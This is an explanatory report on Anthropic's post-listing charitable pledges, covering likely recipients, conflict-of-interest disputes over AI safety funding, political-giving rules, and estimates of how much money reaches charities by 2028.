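AI safety could be a main recipient because of what Anthropic's employees know and whom they know. Karnofsky wrote this year that many of them are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims. Transformer, which quotes the remark, expects the money to favour groups that test AI models, do technical safety research or design workable rules. It says groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, will probably get little.

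That is a forecast by journalists funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, though it agrees with Karnofsky's account and with the political gifts on record. Some likely recipients will turn money away. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, so it would probably refuse a gift from Karnofsky or a founder.

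#### Global health and poverty

Dario Amodei's early gifts to global health are the strongest evidence from a donor of where the money will go. Global health also has organisations that can take large donations from people with no time to research charities. GiveWell's top charities supply malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin supplements and childhood vaccines, mostly in Africa. Transformer points out that if many employees let GiveWell or Coefficient Giving choose for them, much of the money could go to causes unrelated to AI.

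The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on the duty to help the poor has influenced many donors in technology, hopes the new donors will give to reduce extreme poverty. He told the Associated Press that this is a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce it, ABC News reports, but he did not predict that they would choose poverty over other causes.

#### Animal welfare and other causes

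Almost all the evidence that money will go to animal welfare comes from people who hope to receive it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. The Information reported in August that philanthropies were already approaching AI employees and that wild animals and shrimp could be among the beneficiaries. No co-founder appears to have publicly endorsed the cause. But animal charities are small enough that a few early employees could greatly increase their budgets without much changing how the total is divided among causes.

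Political gifts compete with these causes for employees' money, though they don't qualify for the match. One AI safety researcher reported donating $129,000 in 2025 to Bores, Wiener and related political work, which was more than the researcher's income for the year. Transformer does not name the researcher's employer.

### Whether it is "effective altruist money"

Many accounts treat the coming donations as money for effective altruism. In a hostile August article, Pirate Wires (2026) predicted that the new AI multimillionaires would turn to a few organisations aligned with the movement, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports only that the founders' ties to the movement could steer significant sums to AI safety nonprofits.

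The records only partly support this for the co-founders. Dario Amodei's 2010 post is nearly a textbook example of effective altruist reasoning, Kaplan evidently shared the interest, and Clark signed a pledge that came out of the movement. But Daniela Amodei rejects the effective altruist label, three others have said nothing about causes, and at least one of the seven plans a gift that hardly any effective altruist would recommend. None of them has promised to give through the movement's institutions.

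A minority of Anthropic's employees could send most of the shares to causes favoured by effective altruists. Only about 1% of the staff registered for the February conference, and most employees joined after the company had become famous. But effective altruism was much more common among early staff, who probably account for most of the pledged stock and most of the match.

Busy donors may also rely on effective altruism's advisers, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. Someone who suddenly has $20 million to give away and a demanding job will probably want help, and many of the advisers with experience of AI donors come from the movement. This is the most plausible part of the Pirate Wires prediction, but it remains a prediction because most employees cannot yet give away the bulk of their shares.

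Even if the label were accurate, the donors could still give to very different causes. A convinced effective altruist might give everything to malaria prevention or nothing, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe caused by AI is. For a malaria charity, the donors' views on AI risk probably matter more than whether they belong to the movement.

### How GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are preparing

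Some recipients have begun to spend more because they expect Anthropic's staff and other AI donors to follow. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The increase nearly doubled the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. The money comes from Good Ventures, not Anthropic employees, and Coefficient Giving calls it a one-off surge.

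Its main reason is that it expects other donors to arrive. The best opportunities in global health are limited in any one year. If several large donors arrive in 2028, they will have to fund some weaker programmes, even though strong ones lacked money in 2026. A donor with cash now can therefore save more lives by spending early and leaving later years to the new donors. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025 about ordinary donors who expected a lot of Anthropic money to arrive.

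Early spending also gives charities time to grow. They need to hire staff, enter new regions and draw up larger plans before they can spend several times their current budgets.

Two other reasons have less to do with new donors. Coefficient Giving thinks advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that fewer people will need this kind of help later. Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

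Coefficient Giving has lowered its standards to spend the extra money. It used to require global health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $50 and now accepts $100. GiveWell, which compares programmes with giving cash to very poor people, lowered its threshold earlier in the year from 8 times the benefit of cash to 6 times. Coefficient Giving's new standard is about 4.5 times on GiveWell's scale. New donors can therefore expect their money to do somewhat less good than it would have two years ago, though both organisations still consider these programmes excellent.

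The grants themselves show where money would go if Anthropic donors gave through the same route:

| Programme | Place | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sending vaccination teams to children who have had few or no vaccines | Democratic Republic of the Congo | $6.1 million |
| Adding iron to wheat flour | India | $10.2 million |
| Giving infants the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year | Burkina Faso | $6.3 million |

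GiveWell expects the flour programme to reach about 30 million people a year at 17 cents each. The antibiotic programme follows a large randomised trial in which mass treatment cut child mortality by about 14%.

In August, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell made a much larger grant of $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Good Ventures provided $212 million of it. The grant equaled about two-thirds of what GiveWell committed in all of 2025.

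GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and had passed $400 million by the middle of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It expects the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion, and is expanding its research staff's capacity as it prepares for several times that amount.

All of this could prove premature, since Coefficient Giving says future funding is as likely to be low or zero as to be much larger than it anticipates. Coefficient Giving also expects extra money from its own backers, Tuna and Moskovitz. Some of that money may depend on Anthropic's share price too, because the two were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to ABC News.

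### New funds, advisers and smaller charities

Coefficient Giving is also creating more funds for new donors to give to. In September it invited proposals for Launchpad Funds, each with one manager responsible for progress on a single problem in global health or wellbeing. A new fund can get between $200,000 and $10 million to develop its plans, and one that is ready to operate can get $10 million to $50 million or more. Coefficient Giving prefers funds that could raise at least $100 million from other donors over the next several years.

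This continues a change that began before the listing. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it reorganised its work into funds for subjects such as AI safety and animal welfare, which outside donors can join. It seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. In 2026 it also advertised for someone to lead its donor advising, preferably in San Francisco. According to Transformer, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, which also advise donors on AI safety, would probably benefit too.

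GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for a possible increase in donations. This year it secured investment in a supply chain that can provide many more of the mobile phones recipients need to receive the money. It offers them the phones for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment. Nick Allardice, its chief executive, told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic but could not predict what would happen.

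Some charities close to effective altruism lost grants they had counted on when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Shorb says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Kaufman thinks Anthropic money is safer in one respect, because even if AI valuations collapsed, nobody should be able to reclaim completed gifts of stock that employees had earned honestly.

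So far, Bay Area nonprofits can count on much less, mainly the $50 million that Anthropic itself has committed through the San Francisco Foundation. The co-founders have given few details about where in the world their money will go, Focal News reports, and donors who follow effective altruism often prefer to help people in poorer countries. Priya Shanker, who directs the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, told the site that the pledge could be "a game-changer" for nonprofits with stretched budgets.

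## Charities that hold Anthropic stock: the dispute over influence

Some nonprofits likely to receive money from Anthropic's shareholders test AI models, investigate AI companies or lobby for laws to regulate them. Critics say such groups cannot judge Anthropic fairly if their budgets depend on its success. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which these financial ties changed a group's findings.

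### The conflict of interest argument

The argument starts from how few donors fund AI safety work. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving conceded in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Much of the new money will probably come from Anthropic's staff and investors, whose wealth grows with the company's. A group that relies on these donors therefore benefits when Anthropic does well, and may lose its next grant if it offends them. To avoid that, it might soften a report or choose a less awkward research topic.

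The money can have an effect even if everyone is honest and no group changes its views, because donors also decide which groups grow. Groups whose views the donors liked could hire more people and publish more.

Anthropic's own rules don't fully solve the problem. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities in its models, recommends that AI companies pay for outside reviews of their safety claims. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no Anthropic stock could still get much of its money from employees who do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision in February 2026, has acknowledged this possibility.

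### Three kinds of financial tie

#### A charity that keeps the stock

Suppose a charity that evaluates AI models held Anthropic stock worth $20 million at the low on 25 November. By the close on 3 December, the stock would have gained about $12.8 million in value. If the charity's budget was $10 million a year, that gain would exceed a full year's funding.

The best-known charitable holding of Anthropic stock is the stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main backers of Coefficient Giving, moved into a nonprofit in 2025. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, according to the Associated Press. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who posts on X, says it is their foundation, Good Ventures. Bass puts the stake at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and says it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

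Bass's post is weak evidence of who owns the stock, but the growth is plausible because Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold over the same period. If the $7.7 billion reflects the Series H price, the stake was worth about $10.9 billion at the listing price and $15.8 billion on 3 December.

Bass also argues that because Good Ventures pays for the organisations that fund the AI evaluator METR, "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". That is an overstatement, because METR takes no money from AI companies and Good Ventures is not Anthropic. But if Bass is right about the ownership, one of the largest funders of AI safety has billions of dollars at stake in a company that its grantees may have to criticise.

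#### A donor-advised fund that sells the stock

Charities that sponsor donor-advised funds commonly sell donated stock soon after they receive it. A nonprofit that later gets a cash grant from the fund has no direct stake in Anthropic. But the sponsors don't always sell quickly. The 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei gave to donor-advised funds were apparently still there in September, when he could vote them by proxy and Anthropic's stock had no public market.

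A donor who recommends a grant may also still own a lot of Anthropic stock. Donor-advised funds let donors stay anonymous, even to the recipient. Anonymity keeps the charity from trying to please a particular donor, but it also keeps outsiders from checking for a conflict of interest.

#### A charity that hopes for a grant

This situation probably applies to the most groups, and its influence is the hardest to detect. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A donor with Anthropic stock might welcome criticism of OpenAI, since it is Anthropic's main rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation.

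Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant is poorly placed to know the reason, and Coefficient Giving may have refused because it doubts that campaigning for a halt to AI development works.

### The Center for AI Safety's attack on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first.

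*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports CAIS's more detailed charges that Anthropic promoted self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement does not mention charitable giving.

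In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

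#### Who has funded CAIS

CAIS's funding makes it a useful but imperfect example, so the statement doesn't prove that money from Anthropic's investors never silences anyone.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was once CAIS's main supporter. It recommended $5.16 million in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*, 2022) and more the following April. In October 2023, it recommended a final "exit grant" of $1,866,559, meant to cover about a year of operations (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists Good Ventures as the largest recorded funder, with $9.2 million in 2023. Adding the exit grant probably brings the total to about $11 million, a third of the $33 million that Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* estimates CAIS raised from 2022 to 2024.

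CAIS therefore attacked a company in which its former main backers had invested. But it had little of their money left to lose, because the exit grant should have run out around the end of 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CAIS about $3.8 million in 2024 and 2025, by Longterm Wiki's estimate. Most of the fund's money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, so CAIS may have risked offending a current donor with a stake in Anthropic. Another $2.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors many donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show who originally gave it.

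CAIS took money from Anthropic's early investors and still attacked the company, but a group that relied on Anthropic's shareholders for most of its current budget might act differently.

The list of signatories leaves the same doubt. It includes the heads of PauseAI US, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), groups that Transformer had expected to receive little of the Anthropic money. These groups may speak freely because they have little funding to lose, or donors may avoid them because the donors disagree with their views. The names shown on the statement's website do not include the leaders of METR, Redwood Research or Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Their absence proves little, because a group that evaluates AI companies has a good reason not to sign statements about one of them.

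### Other replies to the argument

Anthropic's donors have different political aims. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown has started giving to Republican causes. Other employees have supported Democrats who favour stricter AI laws.

Critics answer that even donors who disagree on some things could send most of their AI safety money in a similar direction, because they share an employer, many friends and advisers, and a financial interest in one company. This worry is reasonable for AI safety groups but much weaker for global health charities, since owning Anthropic stock gives nobody a reason to prefer one malaria charity to another.

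Bass makes the broader claim that Anthropic-linked money creates the public alarm about AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Alexander adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence against Bass's theory, but it doesn't show whether a group funded by Anthropic's shareholders would judge Anthropic as strictly as it judges Anthropic's rivals.

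### Remedies

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic stake to avoid profiting from it personally, according to a spokesperson. Moskovitz had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* profile that describes Moskovitz's fear that Anthropic, and AI generally, are moving too fast for society to control.

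The transfer removed the couple's personal gain, but a nonprofit that keeps the shares still benefits when they rise in value. Selling them and buying a broad mix of investments would remove that interest too. US law probably won't require a sale, because the limit on how much of a business a private foundation can own exempts stakes of up to 2%, and the stake Bass describes is below 1%.

Other organisations have tried refusing donations. *Transformer* compared several policies in March 2026:

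| Organisation | Money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it from companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions; says it is stricter in practice |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it from companies developing the most advanced AI and from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it from large AI companies |
| CAIS, FAR AI and MIRI | Have no published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from these companies' employees |

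Even the strict policies don't necessarily exclude indirect money. Tarbell publishes *Transformer*, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. *Transformer* discloses this in its article, so readers can take it into account.

Open Philanthropy was disclosing personal ties in this small field as early as 2017. When it gave OpenAI $30 million that year, it revealed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. The disclosure let outsiders consider the conflict of interest when judging the grant, but did not remove it.

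Recusal works best for individuals. A charity director who owns Anthropic stock can stay out of decisions about the company, but an organisation whose main job is to evaluate Anthropic can hardly recuse itself from that work. Federal tax law doesn't require US charities to have a written conflict-of-interest policy, though they must report each year whether they have one. These policies usually cover the interests of directors and staff, so they can miss a conflict that comes from the charity's own donors or investments.

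One Anthropic employee considered irrevocably committing all of their equity to charity so that at least one person at the company would visibly be free of this bias. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told *Transformer* that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability mechanisms.

### The objection from the White House and its allies

In mid-September 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was also running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of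 AI "doomerism".

The attacks extended to Anthropic's giving in October, after it announced the Public Benefit Fund. Taylor Budowich, the former White House official who circulated Amodei's 2010 remark about infant deaths, presented the remark as a sign of how people at the company would choose charities. Olson reports that the White House has also emphasised effective altruists' concern for animals and for people who don't exist yet.

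Donors may legally support almost any charitable purpose. A better objection is that taxpayers who think shrimp welfare is absurd would help pay for it. The government forgoes up to about 59 cents in tax for each dollar of stock an employee donates, in which case the donor gives up only about 41 cents. But the same tax rules subsidise gifts to churches and conservative think tanks. Global health will probably receive far more of the money than shrimp welfare, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has himself publicised a founder's planned gift to Trump Accounts.

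The administration's allies also object to the policies the money might promote. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Elmore fears that Anthropic-linked money favours groups that are too gentle with the company, while Bass thinks the money makes groups too alarmist. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites critics who call the campaign against effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

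### What charities may spend on politics

US tax law limits how much donated money can reach politics. A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose a candidate for public office. It may lobby for or against specific legislation, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work.

Many charities can choose a numerical limit instead. They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual budget on lobbying and smaller percentages of the rest, up to a total of $1 million in lobbying a year. A charity that spends $5 million a year could use $400,000 for lobbying, including at most $100,000 to urge the public to contact legislators. Research that presents the facts fully and fairly generally doesn't count as lobbying, even if it favours a particular policy. Large gifts could therefore pay for much more AI policy research while adding fairly little to direct lobbying.

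The rules depend on who spends the money:

| Spender | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Limited | Prohibited |
| Donor-advised fund | Sponsors usually refuse grants earmarked for it, but can support charities that lobby | Prohibited |
| Private foundation | Penalty taxes generally prevent it, but it can give general support to charities that lobby | Prohibited |
| Social welfare group, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed if it is not the main activity |
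| Super PAC | Exists mainly for elections | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |

### Public First Action and the limits on the Fund

Anthropic gave Public First Action, a social welfare group, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. These gifts were separate from the employee match and the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic (2026) says the group can use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate.

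*Transformer* reports that Public First Action backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Anthropic's restriction keeps its own money out of those campaigns, but may free other donors' money for them. Dario Amodei's personal gift of $1 million was different because it went to a super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

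Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify AI companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips. Such rules would constrain Anthropic but could also help it, since a large company can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor.

Anthropic has promised not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. The promise matters because the limits on charities don't apply to a company-owned LLC. Anthropic has not said whether the Fund could support a charity that does some lobbying. At the listing price, 0.1% of the Fund's shares would be worth about $70 million, more than both gifts to Public First Action combined.

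## How much is likely to reach charities, and when

Charities have received very little of the stock that Anthropic and its people have promised, and most donors cannot give the bulk of theirs before spring 2027. The best-known total, TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion, is the value of the shares on one day in November. Charities need to know how many of those shares donors will give, what price the shares will sell for, and how quickly the money will be spent.

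### The $156 billion estimate

TechCrunch made its estimate on the first day of trading, when the stock was at about $95. It counted $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares. It left out the co-founders' pledge, which would have added about $128 billion at that price.

The estimate covers about 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes it by about $1.64 billion. Canelakes recalculated it as about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price and $136 billion at the listing price.

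The latest price is much higher. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* reports that Anthropic's stock gained 4.1% on Friday 4 December. From the previous close of $121.04, that implies a price of about $126 and a total of about $207 billion.

| Date (2026) | Share price | TechCrunch's total | With the co-founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $121 billion | $221 billion |
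| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $136 billion | $248 billion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $144 billion | $262 billion |
| 19 November, TechCrunch's estimate | about $95 | $156 billion | $284 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $175 billion | $318 billion |
| 4 December, implied close | about $126 | $207 billion | $377 billion |

The 30 November price comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It was the first close above $100.

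Between 25 November and 4 December, TechCrunch's total grew by about $86 billion, although no one pledged more shares. That increase equals 14% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. A price of $126 is just above $124.50, the price at which the board could reportedly start adding shares to the Fund. The table doesn't include any such addition, which would be worth about $46 billion.

Canelakes compared the $144 billion with the $617 billion that American donors gave in one year and found that it equalled nearly a quarter of that total. At the latest share price, it would be a third. But Anthropic's shares could take decades to reach charities. If $156 billion were spread evenly over ten years, it would increase annual American giving by about 2.5%.

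### Promised, transferred and spent

The same donation can be reported in the news three times. Suppose an early employee pledges 10,000 shares in 2026. In 2027 the employee moves them into a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic adds 30,000. In 2029 the fund's sponsor sells all 40,000 and grants the proceeds to a malaria charity. If the price stays at $83 a share, the pledge with its match is worth $3.32 million, and so are the transfer and the grant. Adding the three together would give almost $10 million, but the charity would receive $3.32 million.

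Double counting can continue after the money leaves the donor. *Fortune* reported in November that Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation sent most of its 2025 giving to another Musk nonprofit. Such a payment counts as a grant when the foundation makes it, and the money can count again when the other nonprofit spends it.

Almost all of the $156 billion is still at the first stage. The Fund's shares remain inside the company, and most of the shares employees have pledged are probably still in the employees' own accounts. The clearest evidence that some stock has moved further is the roughly $665 million in charitable contributions that Anthropic recorded from January 2025 to March 2026. That is 0.4% of TechCrunch's total, but this understates how many shares were given, because each was worth much less then.

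### When the shares can move

A lock-up stops existing shareholders from flooding the market just after a listing. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results. If both periods run from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | Who may be able to move shares |
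|---|---|
| After first-quarter 2027 results, probably late April or May | Most holders, if the lock-up ends early |
| 17 May 2027 | Most holders, at the latest |
| Around the same time | Co-founders, for a portion of their shares |
| After third-quarter 2027 results, probably October or November | Co-founders, if their lock-up ends early |
| 18 November 2027 | Co-founders, at the latest |

Early release would make little difference to charities. It would bring either date forward by only a few weeks, because companies usually publish quarterly results within about six weeks of the end of the quarter.

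Once the lock-up ends, donors can give shares but don't have to. Many employees will still be waiting for shares to vest, and donors who want a tax deduction for 2027 have until 31 December to transfer their shares. A large part of that year's giving could therefore arrive in the last weeks of the year, too late for charities to spend in 2027. The Public Benefit Fund still has no timetable for its grants.

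### How quickly donor-advised funds pay out

Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which do not have to pay out anything in a given year. But the National Philanthropic Trust, a large sponsor of these funds that collects data on the sector, reported that as a group they granted about $54.8 billion in 2023. That was a payout rate of 23.9%, compared with the roughly 5% required of private foundations.

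Critics object to how the Trust calculates that rate. It divides the year's grants by the assets the funds held at the end of the previous year, which leaves out contributions made during the year. If a fund starts with $100, receives $60, grants $24 and earns nothing on its investments, the Trust's method gives a payout rate of 24%. But the fund granted only 15% of the $160 it had available.

The economist James Andreoni and the law professor Ray Madoff argued in 2020 for including new contributions when calculating payout rates. One way to do so is to divide a year's grants by the sum of those grants and the assets left at the end of the year. Donor-advised funds held about $251.5 billion at the end of 2023, which gives a rate of roughly 18%.

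The Trust's method can reasonably be defended, because donors make many contributions in late December for tax reasons and nobody can expect them to choose charities before New Year's Eve. But it makes payout rates look best when contributions are growing fast, as they may be in 2027. If Anthropic's staff put tens of billions of dollars into these funds that year, any quick grants would raise the reported rate, while the new assets would not be counted until 2028. The second method will therefore be the better guide for 2027.

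Accounts also differ widely, and a few very active donors can raise the average in either rate. A 2021 study of about 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations found that more than a third had made no grants in the previous year. Some of those donors may have been saving for a large gift, so an account can be less dormant than a single year suggests. Transfers from one donor-advised fund to another can also count as grants, even though no working charity has received the money.

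If the share price stayed the same, a fund that paid out 24% of its remaining balance each year would distribute half its starting balance in about two and a half years. At 18% it would take three and a half years, and at 5% more than 13. But a fund that paid out 18% a year and kept the rest in Anthropic stock would still grow if the stock rose by 25% a year.

### What happened to earlier pledges

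#### The Giving Pledge

The closest precedent for the co-founders' pledge is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. It asks billionaires to promise more than half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Like the Anthropic pledge, it is not legally binding.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies examined how well the pledge's 256 signatories had kept it. They concentrated on the 57 American individuals and couples who joined in the first year, comparing estimates of their wealth with public records of gifts and their foundations' tax filings. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. The researchers judged that only one living couple in the group, Laura and John Arnold, had given away enough to meet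 the pledge.

"The Giving Pledge at 15" found that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had fulfilled their pledge. Those who signed in 2010 had given away an estimated $206 billion, but about 80% of it went to private foundations, which probably still had much of it invested.

The organisation behind the Giving Pledge called the report misleading, saying it relied on incomplete data and left out some forms of giving. It has a point about living signatories, who can still keep their promise by leaving money in a will. The count for those who have died is a fairer test, though it covers only 22 people. If Anthropic's founders kept their promises at the same rate, charities would get about $40 billion of the $112 billion pledged at the listing price. This estimate is crude because a donor who falls short may still give billions.

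Anthropic's founders may do better than signatories of the Giving Pledge. Their pledge covers one stock, outsiders can follow most of their gifts, and they can give the shares away without losing control of the company. The seven also work together and made the same promise, so anyone who fell far behind would have to explain it to the other six. But they have announced no deadline, whereas a Giving Pledge signatory has clearly broken the promise if they have given nothing by the time their estate is settled.

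Rising wealth caused much of the gap in the institute's figures, since a donor can give steadily and still get richer. Counting the shares given away avoids that problem. A founder who gave away 5% of their remaining stock each year would need about 31 years to reach 80%. At 10% a year it would take about 15 years, and at 20% about seven.

#### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, before the stock had a public market. The seven co-founders say they will also give away most of theirs.

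Their example is encouraging about whether donors transfer the money, but less so about how quickly. Their organisation, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press, or roughly $670 million a year on average. At that pace, a typical Anthropic founder would need about 24 years to fulfil a pledge worth $16 billion at the listing price.

Coefficient Giving started small and now spends much faster than its historical average, so a founder who used it or a similar organisation could move more quickly. But Moskovitz and Tuna had years to hire staff and work out what to fund, and Tuna made philanthropy a full-time job. Most of Anthropic's founders are still running an AI company. They also built Anthropic, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors who already had another fortune, which may have made their stake in it easier to part with.

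#### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million in grants and investments.

Most of the money behind the FTX Future Fund belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and a few colleagues. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. Bloomberg's estimate of Bankman-Fried's fortune fell from about $16 billion to almost nothing within a week. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants, although some recipients had already hired people.

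Charities could lose even donations they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes the movement as still recovering.

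Nothing suggests that Anthropic's wealth rests on fraud. Its shares trade on Nasdaq, it publishes accounts, and it holds no deposits that customers could withdraw. It also has more donors, so one person's ruin would not end the giving.

A charity that spends promised money before receiving it could still end up in much the same position as the Future Fund's grantees, because nearly all of Anthropic's promised giving depends on the price of one company's stock. Donor-advised funds face that risk until they sell their shares. The Public Benefit Fund faces it too, and would be worth least if Anthropic were in serious trouble. Charities could reasonably plan for Anthropic money now, but they should be cautious about signing leases or hiring permanent staff on the basis of a pledge.

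### A rough estimate for 2028

The first full year in which most donors could move their stock will be 2028. Nobody yet knows how much charities will receive that year, but simple assumptions give a rough estimate. All amounts below use the listing price of $83.

1. Employees transfer half of their pledged shares by the end of 2027, and Anthropic matches them. Donor-advised funds then hold about $33 billion. If they pay out 18% to 24% of it in 2028, charities receive between $6 billion and $8 billion.
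2. The Public Benefit Fund spends 5% of its stock, the rate required of private foundations. That adds $3.5 billion.
3. The co-founders put a tenth of their shares, worth $14 billion, into foundations or donor-advised funds before 2028. If those pay out 5% to 24%, charities receive another $0.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

The total is roughly $10 billion to $15 billion at the listing price. It would be $15 billion to $22 billion at the latest price of $126 a share, and $9 billion to $13 billion at November's low. The analysts cited by *Wired* expect Anthropic to add $15 billion a year to donations, which is near the top of the range at the listing price and near the bottom at the latest price.

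The estimate for employees is the firmest, since they have a generous match and know when they can begin. The estimates for the Fund and the founders are closer to guesses. If neither gave anything by 2028, charities would get $6 billion to $8 billion, about 1% of what Americans gave in 2025. Grants in 2027 will probably be much smaller than in 2028, because little of that year will remain after the lock-up ends.

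### Whether charities could use the money

Nan Ransohoff's estimate of at least $37 billion a year covers the leading American AI companies, not just Anthropic. It comes from a widely read May 2026 blog post, and the Associated Press called the estimate "napkin math".

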